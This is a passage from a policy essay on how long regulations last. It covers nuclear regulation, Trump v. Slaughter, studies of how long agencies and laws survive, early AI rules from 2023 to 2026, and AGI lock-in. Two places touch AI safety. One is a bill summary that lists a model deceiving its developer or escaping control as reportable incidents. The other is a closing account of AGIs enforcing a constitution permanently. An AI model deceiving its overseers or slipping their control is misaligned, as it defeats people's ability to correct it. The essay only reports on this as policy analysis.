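The two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, are weak evidence for this view. The NRC licensed them in 2012, and they opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and billions of dollars over budget. Utilities also obtained licences for several other reactors that they never built. Safety advocates blame cheap natural gas and a lack of finance rather than licensing. In E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, calls the overhaul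 "an experiment to test the tech bros' theory". His criticism applies best to conventional plants. A slow review could harm a start-up with an unfamiliar design and little money much more than it would a large utility.

Three former NRC chairs, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025), object mainly to the loss of independence. In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, they warn that mixing promotion with safety leads to corner-cutting "at best". They also expect American companies to lose sales, because an NRC licence now helps a design win approval abroad. In *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Burns credits the agency itself with working to preserve its independence and technical rigour while it modernised quickly.

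Beyond Nuclear's *NRC's "Nuclear Rubberstamp Commission" Rule* goes further, arguing that the orders and rules undo the separation between promoting and regulating nuclear power that Congress created in 1974. The campaign group has a point about the test reactors, because the department that promotes a design now produces some of the evidence for its safety. But the NRC still issues the licences, and Congress asked for faster reviews. The case against the president's control over the commissioners is stronger, because Congress had expressly restricted that control.

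### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court has since made that restriction very hard to enforce. In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service was inconsistent with his priorities. The law protected her in the same terms as Hanson, and the Court upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Congress then gave similar protection to many more commissions, including the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and the NRC in 1974.

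On 29 June 2026, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. In the Court's view, the trade commission exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the precedent when it designed agencies. Roberts answered that this was "precisely the problem", because Congress could not acquire a power by using it for a long time.

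The ruling formally covers only the trade commission. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the central bank's distinct history. In *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026), Ari Peskoe of Harvard notes that the Court did not expressly end the protection of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The NRC writes rules, issues licences and imposes penalties, so its commissioners have very likely lost their protection too. The ruling changes less for the FCC, because the Communications Act never contained a limit on removing commissioners, although people had long assumed one.

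Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Congress had wanted areas such as nuclear energy kept at a distance from party politics. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, told Clark and colleagues that the energy commission had resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term, but that she strongly doubted it would resist again. Roberts thought independence had often just made agencies more obedient to Congress. Both claims could be true of different agencies.

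Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have given these commissions so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Congress could take the power back, but it would probably have to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service suggests smaller steps, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes, before a commission can act. The text of the 1974 law still limits the grounds for removing an NRC commissioner, but the independence that Congress meant it to protect now depends largely on the president's restraint.

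### Whether meanings will now change more slowly

The end of *Chevron* should slow changes where a case depends on a definition. A future Democratic FCC cannot restore net neutrality just by explaining why it prefers the other category. It would need a new law, or a court willing to disagree with the Sixth Circuit. *Loper Bright* also left earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* in place, and under it courts give more weight to interpretations that an agency adopted early and kept. The first official reading of a new law could therefore last longer than it used to. But agencies do not always start with one clear reading. In 1998 the FCC classed internet access as an information service and the telephone-line transmission that carried it as a telecommunications service, so both sides could claim early support.

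Courts can also change their minds or disagree with each other, as they have over product design and Section 230. When opponents challenge an FCC order in several appeals courts at once, a lottery decides which court hears the case. That is how the 2024 rules went to the appeals court in Cincinnati. Some disputes that used to depend on who won the presidency will now depend on which judges hear the case. Those judges serve for life, so their rulings should change less often and may be harder to reverse.

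Agencies can still change policy where Congress gave them discretion. *Chevron* played little part in the changes to reactor licensing, and its end will not prevent the next NRC from undoing them. The FCC also has broad power to act in the "public interest", as its threats to broadcasters in 2026 showed. *Slaughter* is likely to make these policies change faster, because a new president no longer has to wait for commissioners' terms to expire.

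## How long policies last in larger samples

The choices followed so far are not a random sample. The public-interest standard and Section 230 are well known partly because they are still in force, while historians seldom write about a rule that Congress dropped after six years. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that people call federal programmes immortal because they look at survivors such as Social Security and do not see the ones that ended. Researchers can correct for this by listing every agency, programme or law of some kind before checking what became of each one.

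### What the survivors hide

If every rule has the same chance *h* of repeal each year, the share still in force after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>

The table shows how many of 100 rules would remain.

| Yearly chance of repeal | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 78 | 61 | 37 |
| 2% | 82 | 60 | 36 | 13 |
| 5% | 60 | 28 | 8 | 1 |

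If 5 percent of the remaining rules end each year, only about 8 of the 100 reach their fiftieth year. People then draw their examples from those 8, and anyone who studies only them will conclude that such rules last.

In practice some rules are safer than others, which creates another illusion, that rules become safer with age. Suppose that 50 of the 100 rules have a yearly risk of 1 percent and the other 50 a risk of 10 percent. The average risk in the first year is 5.5 percent. After fifty years about 30 of the safer rules remain and probably none of the riskier ones, so the average has fallen to about 1 percent. No individual rule has become safer, but an observer who noticed that old rules rarely fall might conclude that age had strengthened them, perhaps because supporters had organised around them. Path dependence predicts a falling risk, but the average risk also falls when the riskier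 rules simply disappear sooner.

### Agencies

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that this method misses every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. He adds that people remember the old agencies that still exist and forget those that closed, such as the Grain Futures Administration and the U.S. Shipping Board.

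Lewis used the government's official manual to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended, which is 59 percent, although the article gives the figure as 62. His data cover about 6,500 years of agency life, so just under 4 percent of agencies ended in an average year. If that risk stayed the same as agencies aged, about 14 in 100 would last 50 years.

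Politics explained many of the endings. An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about two thirds higher if the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which fits the idea that veto points (stages at which a change can be blocked) protect a rule.

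Lewis counts an agency as ended if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even when its staff carried on elsewhere. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The Atomic Energy Commission also counts as ended, though civilians still make warheads and license reactors. The figures therefore describe the agencies themselves and probably overstate how often the government stopped doing something.

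Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used a corrected version of the same data to study how an agency's risk of being closed changes with age. They excluded temporary agencies, leaving a sample of 398, 57 percent of which had ended. An older theory held that agencies are most fragile at birth and grow safer as they win supporters. Carpenter and Lewis instead expected the risk to start low, rise to a peak and then fall. They reasoned that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its rare public failures, and should wait for such evidence before closing it because closure is expensive and hard to reverse.

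The data broadly fit this prediction, although the timing of the peak is uncertain. The article's abstract puts it five years after an agency's creation, but the conclusion says twelve. Agencies were also less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was larger. That makes sense if closing an agency costs money at first, though it is surprising if governments close agencies to save money.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied why British executive agencies, which carry out government services under a minister, were closed between 1989 and 2012. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than the others. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention, and the replacements performed no better. This suggests that an agency's survival isn't proof that it works well, though the pattern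 may differ in the United States, which has far more veto points than Britain.

### Programmes and laws

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal programmes after Congress had created them. The sample was all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of either changing substantially or ending, but only a 1 percent chance of ending. At those rates, about 90 of 100 programmes would still exist after ten years, but only 60 to 66 would have lasted without changing substantially.

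Programmes were most at risk when the balance of parties in Congress was very different from when the programme began. After about ten years they became harder to change. The researchers think this is partly because interest groups and officials had had time to build support for them. That is plausible, but some of the pattern could also come from weak programmes being removed early.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asked instead how long major laws last before Congress amends them. They found that amendment was more likely if, when the law passed, different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, or the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. This is a demanding test of survival, since an amendment may strengthen a law or barely change it. By this test, Section 230 lasted less than three years, because Congress made a minor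 amendment to it in 1998.

Avoiding outright repeal is a much easier test for a law to pass. No official list of repeals exists, so Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking*, used newspapers and reference books to compile a list of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals came in bursts, typically when a united party took control of Congress after a long time in the minority. Using a model, they estimated that a moderate increase in Republican unity in 1995 roughly tripled the chance of repeal. Tax laws and wartime laws were especially likely to be repealed. Because the list depends on what journalists and historians thought important, it probably misses little-noticed repeals of minor rules.

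Some laws have survived determined attempts to repeal them. Ragusa and Birkhead's later book, *Congress in Reverse*, opens with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law that Republicans voted more than fifty times to repeal. In 2017 they controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency, but still failed to repeal most of it. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, count the Republican campaign as one of only three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure. Another targeted a clause of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states limit the power of trade unions. Democratic platforms called for repealing all or part of that Act nine times between 1948 and 1980, without success.

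The third drive, against Prohibition, succeeded in 1933, fourteen years after the states ratified the ban on alcohol. Prohibition was in the Constitution, which is much harder to change than a statute, so the legal difficulty of repeal alone cannot explain which of the three measures survived.

The Affordable Care Act is still law, but Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress or the courts have removed or cut back several of its most important provisions, some of which never took effect. He traces this partly to compromises that helped the law pass but made it easier to undo. A study that counted only repeals of whole laws would miss these changes.

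The older samples may also be a poor guide to the present. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, argues that political polarisation has made Congress even less likely to amend broad statutes such as the Sherman Antitrust Act. Ragusa and Birkhead's results suggest that polarisation has the opposite effect when one party wins control of both chambers, because more united parties repeal more laws. Polarisation could therefore produce long periods of deadlock with occasional bursts of repeal.

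### What difference passing a measure makes

None of these studies shows what would have happened if a measure had not passed. A popular law might still be in force after fifty years, but if it would have passed two years later anyway, the original vote made little difference. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed this by studying close referendums in American states since 1900, using the later histories of more than 800 policies.

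A measure that wins 50.5 percent of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5 percent, except that it becomes law. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers therefore isolates the effect of passing. Suppose that after forty years 65 of 100 narrow winners are in force, and so are 22 of 100 narrow losers, because voters or legislators adopted them later. The winners' survival rate is 65 percent, but passing raised the chance that a policy would be in force by only 43 percentage points.

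Freitas-Groff found a real effect of more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. So more than 40 percent of the narrow winners were still in force a century later, which implies an average yearly risk of ending of less than 1 percent. This is far below the risk Lewis found for agencies. The two results are compatible, since a policy can continue when its agency closes, and the samples cover different levels of government.

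The result is strong evidence that a decision can matter for a very long time, even when it could easily have gone the other way. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns in state legislation, in Congress and in referendums abroad. The effect was about as large in states where it was hard to put a measure on the ballot as in states where it was easy, which suggests that formal obstacles are not the main reason for it.

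But the effect was weaker for some kinds of policy. In a simulation, it was about a quarter smaller after 100 years for proposals with more than 55 percent support, since these would probably have passed eventually anyway. Policies that affected many people directly or received a lot of news coverage also persisted less. In Congress, a defeated proposal often passed later in a weaker form, so the effect may be smaller where people can bargain over the details. Rules for an important new technology tend to affect many people, receive a lot of news coverage and be negotiable, so the figure of 40 points may be too high for them.

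Local votes on land conservation give a less striking result. Towns that narrowly rejected a measure later passed about 0.28 more such measures, on average, than towns that narrowly approved one, so many of the defeats were temporary.

### Four technology rules that did not last

**The steamboat law of 1838.** In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law within three months. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, describes how little the law specified. Local judges appointed the inspectors, who decided for themselves whether a boiler was safe and how many lifeboats were "suitable". In July 1852 the *Henry Clay*, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was lost near New York with at least seventy lives. Thirty-three days later Congress passed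 an amendment that replaced the 1838 rules with detailed standards, boiler tests and licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement remained local and sometimes corrupt, and in 1865 more than 1,700 people died when the overloaded *Sultana* exploded. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service, whose duties the Coast Guard still performs.

In 1938 Congress put airline routes and fares under federal control, and the Civil Aeronautics Board soon took over that role. No new major airline was admitted for the next forty years. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged much less, so critics could show how much extra passengers were paying under its fares. The board began to relax its own rules in the 1970s. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out its control of routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Carpenter and Lewis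 studied only legal endings, but they name the board as an agency that had arguably ended in practice before it legally closed. Another federal agency continued to regulate air safety.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, or DNA joined from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the year before, biologists had discussed the danger of accidentally creating a harmful microbe. The guidelines banned some experiments in laboratories that NIH funded and required special containment for others. As experiments accumulated without a known outbreak, NIH relaxed the guidelines, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the work they originally covered. NIH could do this by itself because Congress had never made the guidelines law. They still exist in a revised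 form, so they count as short-lived only if judged by their effect.

In the early 1990s the United States still classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. Netscape therefore sold a weaker version of its browser abroad, with 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in about eight days. Foreign firms already offered stronger products, and American companies complained that they were losing sales for no gain in security. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which had milder rules. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to export most consumer products with keys of any length after a technical review, though some controls remain.

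### Why these rules fell

In all four cases, experience produced fairly clear evidence against the original rule. Passengers kept dying on inspected steamboats, airlines outside the board's control were cheaper, the feared microbes did not appear, and a researcher broke the permitted encryption. The evidence about the rules that lasted is harder to interpret. For example, it is difficult to prove that a station has failed to serve the "public interest". The 1838 law was also vague but did not last, perhaps because a wrecked steamboat is such obvious proof of failure.

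Other explanations fit only some of the cases. Software companies and biologists were well organised and wanted looser rules, whereas commercial broadcasters and online services wanted to keep the rules that protected them. But most airlines also wanted to keep the board's protection, and they lost. Officials could relax the encryption and DNA rules without Congress, as the FCC did when it dropped the Fairness Doctrine, but changing the rules on steamboat safety and airline fares took new laws. The board lasted forty years, which was not short by the standards of Lewis's sample.

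With so few cases, it is easy to find an explanation that fits by accident. A historian might compare these four rules with four that lasted: the public-interest standard, Section 230, nuclear secrecy and the limit on liability for reactor accidents. If the historian considers twenty possible causes, each with no real influence and an even chance of being present in any given case, the chance that at least one will separate the two groups perfectly is about one in seven. The real risk is probably higher, because a historian who knows how each case ended can adjust the description of a cause until it fits.

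## 2023–2026: The first AI rules are made and some are quickly reversed

Most American AI rules so far have taken the forms that were easiest to undo in the older cases. Between October 2023 and December 2026, two presidents issued executive orders on AI, federal agencies wrote guidance and several states passed laws. Congress passed no general law on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The European Union passed a comprehensive law in 2024, then postponed the law's main requirements before they took effect.

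### Biden's order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It gave agencies across the government tasks on AI safety and risk management (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). Its firmest demand on companies was that anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations inform the Commerce Department and share the results of safety tests. This demand relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

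President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department had not finished the regulation that would have made the reports routine.

Some of the institutions survived the revocation. The department kept the small AI Safety Institute it had set up to test models, and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). New guidance in April 2025 also kept the chief AI officers that Biden's officials had required in each agency. The concern behind the order returned after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. By early June the White House had issued its own order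 on AI security (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It lets agencies buy a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, only if the model is truthful and shows "ideological neutrality". In December the White House budget office required agencies to write this condition into new contracts, ask vendors for documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and give staff a way to report biased answers. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

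The order therefore changed practice through contracts without changing any statutes, and another president could revoke it in a day. Like the public-interest standard, the order attaches a loosely defined duty to something the government hands out. A company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it, whereas nobody can broadcast without a licence. But developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a federal contract term could affect what other customers get.

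### The contest over state laws

By February 2026 state legislators had introduced about 1,200 AI bills and members of Congress more than 300, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). Many companies wanted Congress to override the state laws with federal law, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that clause by 99 votes to 1. According to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), House Republican leaders considered in November attaching pre-emption to the annual defence bill. The final bill left it out.

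Trump then tried without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the steps:

- An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant.
- In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
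- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would give way wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

None of these steps can repeal a state law. The order directs federal lawyers, the framework is a set of recommendations, and the statement would be one agency's interpretation. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state laws.

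Colorado nevertheless changed its law. Its AI Act of 2024, aimed at discrimination by automated systems, was the broadest in the country. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already postponed the Act in August 2025, before Trump's order.

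### Congress looks for a bill

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would regulate frontier AI developers and pre-empt some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption.

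They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations to check developers' work. The incidents would include theft of a model, loss of control over one, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports.

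On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor. Suppose the federal rule gave a developer fifteen days to report an incident and a state gave three. A ceiling would cancel the state's stricter rule, while a floor would leave it in force. Someone would have to decide which law is stricter, and when the two are designed differently, that will not always be as easy as comparing deadlines.

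Senators were working on a separate draft. In September it was reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By then negotiators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Meanwhile, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

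Democrats won both chambers in November, and AI became an issue in their Senate leadership contest. In a letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked the candidates for a plan to regulate AI from the first day and suggested a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland promised mandatory independent evaluations and a joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is an obvious precedent, but it handled every atomic energy bill. Van Hollen's committee would probably be weaker, because he also wants existing committees to oversee AI.

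Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. By early December 2026, none of the pre-emption proposals had become law.

### Europe postpones its main duties

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It took effect in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The largest group of duties concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rest, which cover AI built into products such as medical devices, were due to apply a year later.

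In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The National Law Review gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The difficulty of passing a law usually protects the rule already in force, and these duties would have applied if legislators had failed to agree on a delay. The Commission, the Parliament and the member governments still all accepted one, and they completed it in about eight months. Colorado also replaced its Act before it applied. A rule that does not yet apply has few of the supports that Pierson describes. Some companies have spent money preparing for it, but no officials have years of practice in enforcing it, and the people it would protect have not yet received any benefit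 they could lose.

| Choice | Legal form | Position in December 2026 | Layer that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Executive order | Revoked after 15 months | Text; CAISI continues |
| Neutrality in federal purchasing, 2025 | Executive order, then contract terms | In force | Practice |
| Campaign against state AI laws, 2025 | Executive order | In force, with no court ruling on it | Practice |
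| National standard, 2026 | White House recommendations | Not enacted | None |
| Pre-emption by the trade commission, 2026 | Draft policy statement | Still a proposal | Interpretation, if adopted |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | State statute | Replaced before it applied | Text |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, 2024 | EU regulation | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Text, but mainly the dates |

### The nuclear precedent

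People who want a strong regulator often point to nuclear energy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024). Senator John Hickenlooper wants to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to the headline of Gioino's *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026).

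Two fellows of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, use the same history to argue for a regulator that helps business. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they praise the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 for keeping private reactors under a single federal agency. They credit this framework with letting the country commercialise nuclear technology safely, and conclude that AI also needs clear, centralised federal rules.

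The history supports only part of this. The 1954 Act has lasted, and companies did build reactors under it. But it was Congress's second attempt at a nuclear law, and Congress later split up the single agency, partly because it both promoted and regulated the industry. Federal control was also incomplete. From 1959 states could take over licensing of many radioactive materials, and in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new reactors on economic grounds.

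Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, draws a different lesson from the earlier Act of 1946. American policymakers expected to keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, and this attitude lingered after the Soviet test of 1949 made it implausible. He warns that a monopoly on frontier AI might be equally unrealistic. Britain's development of its own bomb supports his warning. He thinks a nuclear model would suit AI only if AI poses broad dangers, requires large resources to develop, and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor, as bombs depend on fissionable material.

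The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules may apply directly to AI. Restricted Data is secret no matter who produces it, and the definition does not obviously exclude information produced by a computer. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* examines whether the Act covers nuclear information in AI models and limits what states can do about it. If a court ruled that the Act covers this information, a definition from 1946 would govern a technology that Congress had never considered.

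### The internet as a precedent

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it reclassified internet access in 2015, wrote the Brookings essay on the Telecommunications Act of 1996. He argues that Congress was wise to regulate market power without dictating how technology should develop. Congress told the FCC to find chokepoints, such as the wires into people's homes, and stop their owners from shutting out competitors. For AI, he wants an independent expert agency that would first guarantee fair access to chips, computing power and models, and then oversee safety and civil rights.

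Wheeler concedes that "scale won", because telephone, cable and broadcasting companies merged until the industry was highly concentrated again. The 1996 Act is therefore better evidence that a law's text can outlast its purpose than that his method works. Congress also did make a prediction about technology when it wrote the Act's two categories, and the FCC kept moving internet access between them. The Act addressed the emerging internet in Section 230, although Wheeler writes that it did not.

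His order of steps is doubtful too. He rightly says that officials cannot audit systems they cannot access, but a government inspector can examine a reactor even if rival companies have no right to use it. Four months after he wrote, *Trump v. Slaughter* made it much harder for Congress to create the independent agency he wants.

Vermeer treats the internet's technical standards as perhaps the best example of governance led by the private sector. The government paid for early research and left engineers free to design the network. He would copy this model only where AI poses little risk, because the internet's founders did not face obvious dangers to life or national security. That caution seems right. His account concentrates on engineering, but private companies also relied on Section 230 and a government-supervised root zone.

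Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, compares the White House framework of March 2026 to Section 230. In GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates*, she says both provide a "shield", though Section 230 blocks private lawsuits and the framework would stop agencies from dictating content. That difference makes the comparison weak. Section 326 of the Communications Act, which bars the FCC from censoring broadcasts, is a closer match. A law resembling Section 230 would protect a developer from lawsuits over what other people did with its model.

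The framework does repeat one feature of the 1990s by leaving the courts to decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted works. Elluru thinks the courts are well suited to that task. But one early ruling, *Zeran*, shaped Section 230 for decades, and an early copyright ruling could last as long, even if people now describe the policy as wait-and-see.

### Software and consensus

Vermeer uses encryption as the precedent for AI that is easy to copy. In the 1970s the National Security Agency tried to stop federal funding of research on codes, and told an engineers' association that a symposium would violate arms-export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the agency began talking to academics in 1979, and they agreed on limited reviews. That consensus ended as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of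 rules that depend on controlling the distribution of software, including the numerical weights that make up an AI model.

The fate of the export controls supports this warning, although he thinks they probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption. He also reports that designers built weak options into their standards to satisfy the rules, and that in 2023, long after most of the controls had ended, researchers traced vulnerabilities in a radio standard used by emergency services to this practice.

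Vermeer argues that rules succeed when the people involved share norms, as biologists did when they paused some DNA experiments in the 1970s. A 2023 call for a pause in AI development lacked such a consensus, and developers ignored it. This is a reasonable account of why rules work, but it does not explain why they last. The DNA rules soon lost most of their force, while Section 230 has survived despite critics in both parties.

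*Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues first that disputes over content will probably destroy any bipartisan agreement on AI. In 2015, about three quarters of each party's members thought technology companies had a good effect on the country, but the parties later wanted opposite changes to Section 230. The stalemate since then supports Frank's argument, and the "woke AI" order has already brought the dispute into AI policy. But Congress has passed narrow laws on sex trafficking and non-consensual images, so general disagreement about speech does not block all legislation.

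Frank also warns that antitrust agencies have often lost in court, that the law on harm from software is unclear, and that voluntary promises are not enough. As an example of the last problem, he cites a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, which many companies joined but few used. The FRONTIER Act would address this problem by making incident reports compulsory. The 2026 verdicts against Meta and Google have begun to clarify liability for design, though not specifically for AI.

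### Which choices could last

The executive orders are the most vulnerable. They are not statutes, no industry depends on them, and a president who opposes them can revoke them. CAISI is somewhat safer because it has already survived one change of president. The June draft would have written it into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Lewis's figures on agencies created by statute suggest that this would make it safer still.

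State laws on frontier developers, such as those of California and New York, have more of the features that protected older rules. They are statutes, and a company that has set up procedures to comply has less reason to fight them. Their opponents in Congress are divided between those who want a strict federal law instead and those who want very little regulation, so the state laws may survive as the second choice of both groups, much as Section 230 has. But they lack a large dedicated agency, and Colorado's retreat shows that a state legislature can back down even if Congress never acts.

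Obernolte and Trahan have argued that AI policy will be "built to last" only if both parties write it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The older cases offer limited support for this. The Senate passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without opposition, but later Congresses replaced most of it. Other features would help the FRONTIER Act last. It would be a statute with an office to run it, and the private organisations it licensed would depend on it for business.

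AI companies currently depend most on the freedom to release a model without a federal licence. Congress has never voted to establish that freedom, but companies have built their businesses on it and have begun defending their interests in elections. A political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models is the most direct challenge to that freedom so far. Licensing can still come after an industry has formed, as it did in radio, where hundreds of stations were on the air when Congress passed the 1927 Act. But those stations needed the government to stop them from interfering with one another, and AI developers have no comparable reason to want a licence.

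## Why AI might break the historical pattern, in either direction

All the rules described so far, including the recent ones on AI, depend on people who eventually retire, lose office or die. Some researchers think AI could end this turnover, because a government could have machines enforce its rules indefinitely. A choice made when such machines arrive might then outlast any earlier law. Others expect choices about AI to be short-lived, since the technology changes quickly and many companies and countries are competing to build it.

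### How a choice could last for millions of years

Early versions of the argument for extreme persistence were thin. The writer Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make this the most important century, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". In 2022, *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, made the argument more carefully. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. The paper examines what AGI would make possible, and does not predict that anyone will do it.

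AI might help early rules last longer by preserving a way to interpret them as well as their text. Computers can copy a file exactly, compare the copies and repair any that have decayed. A written constitution can also survive for centuries, but nobody can ask its dead authors what they meant. With an AI system trained to understand the constitution, people could still ask how to interpret it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how AI systems would then enforce the constitution. A government would train an AGI to uphold the constitution and keep copies of it in several places. The government would either let the AGI run the country or design every military and police robot to obey the constitution. Systems that keep learning might slowly change their goals, so the government would sometimes reload the original AGI to check its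 successors. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the American constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

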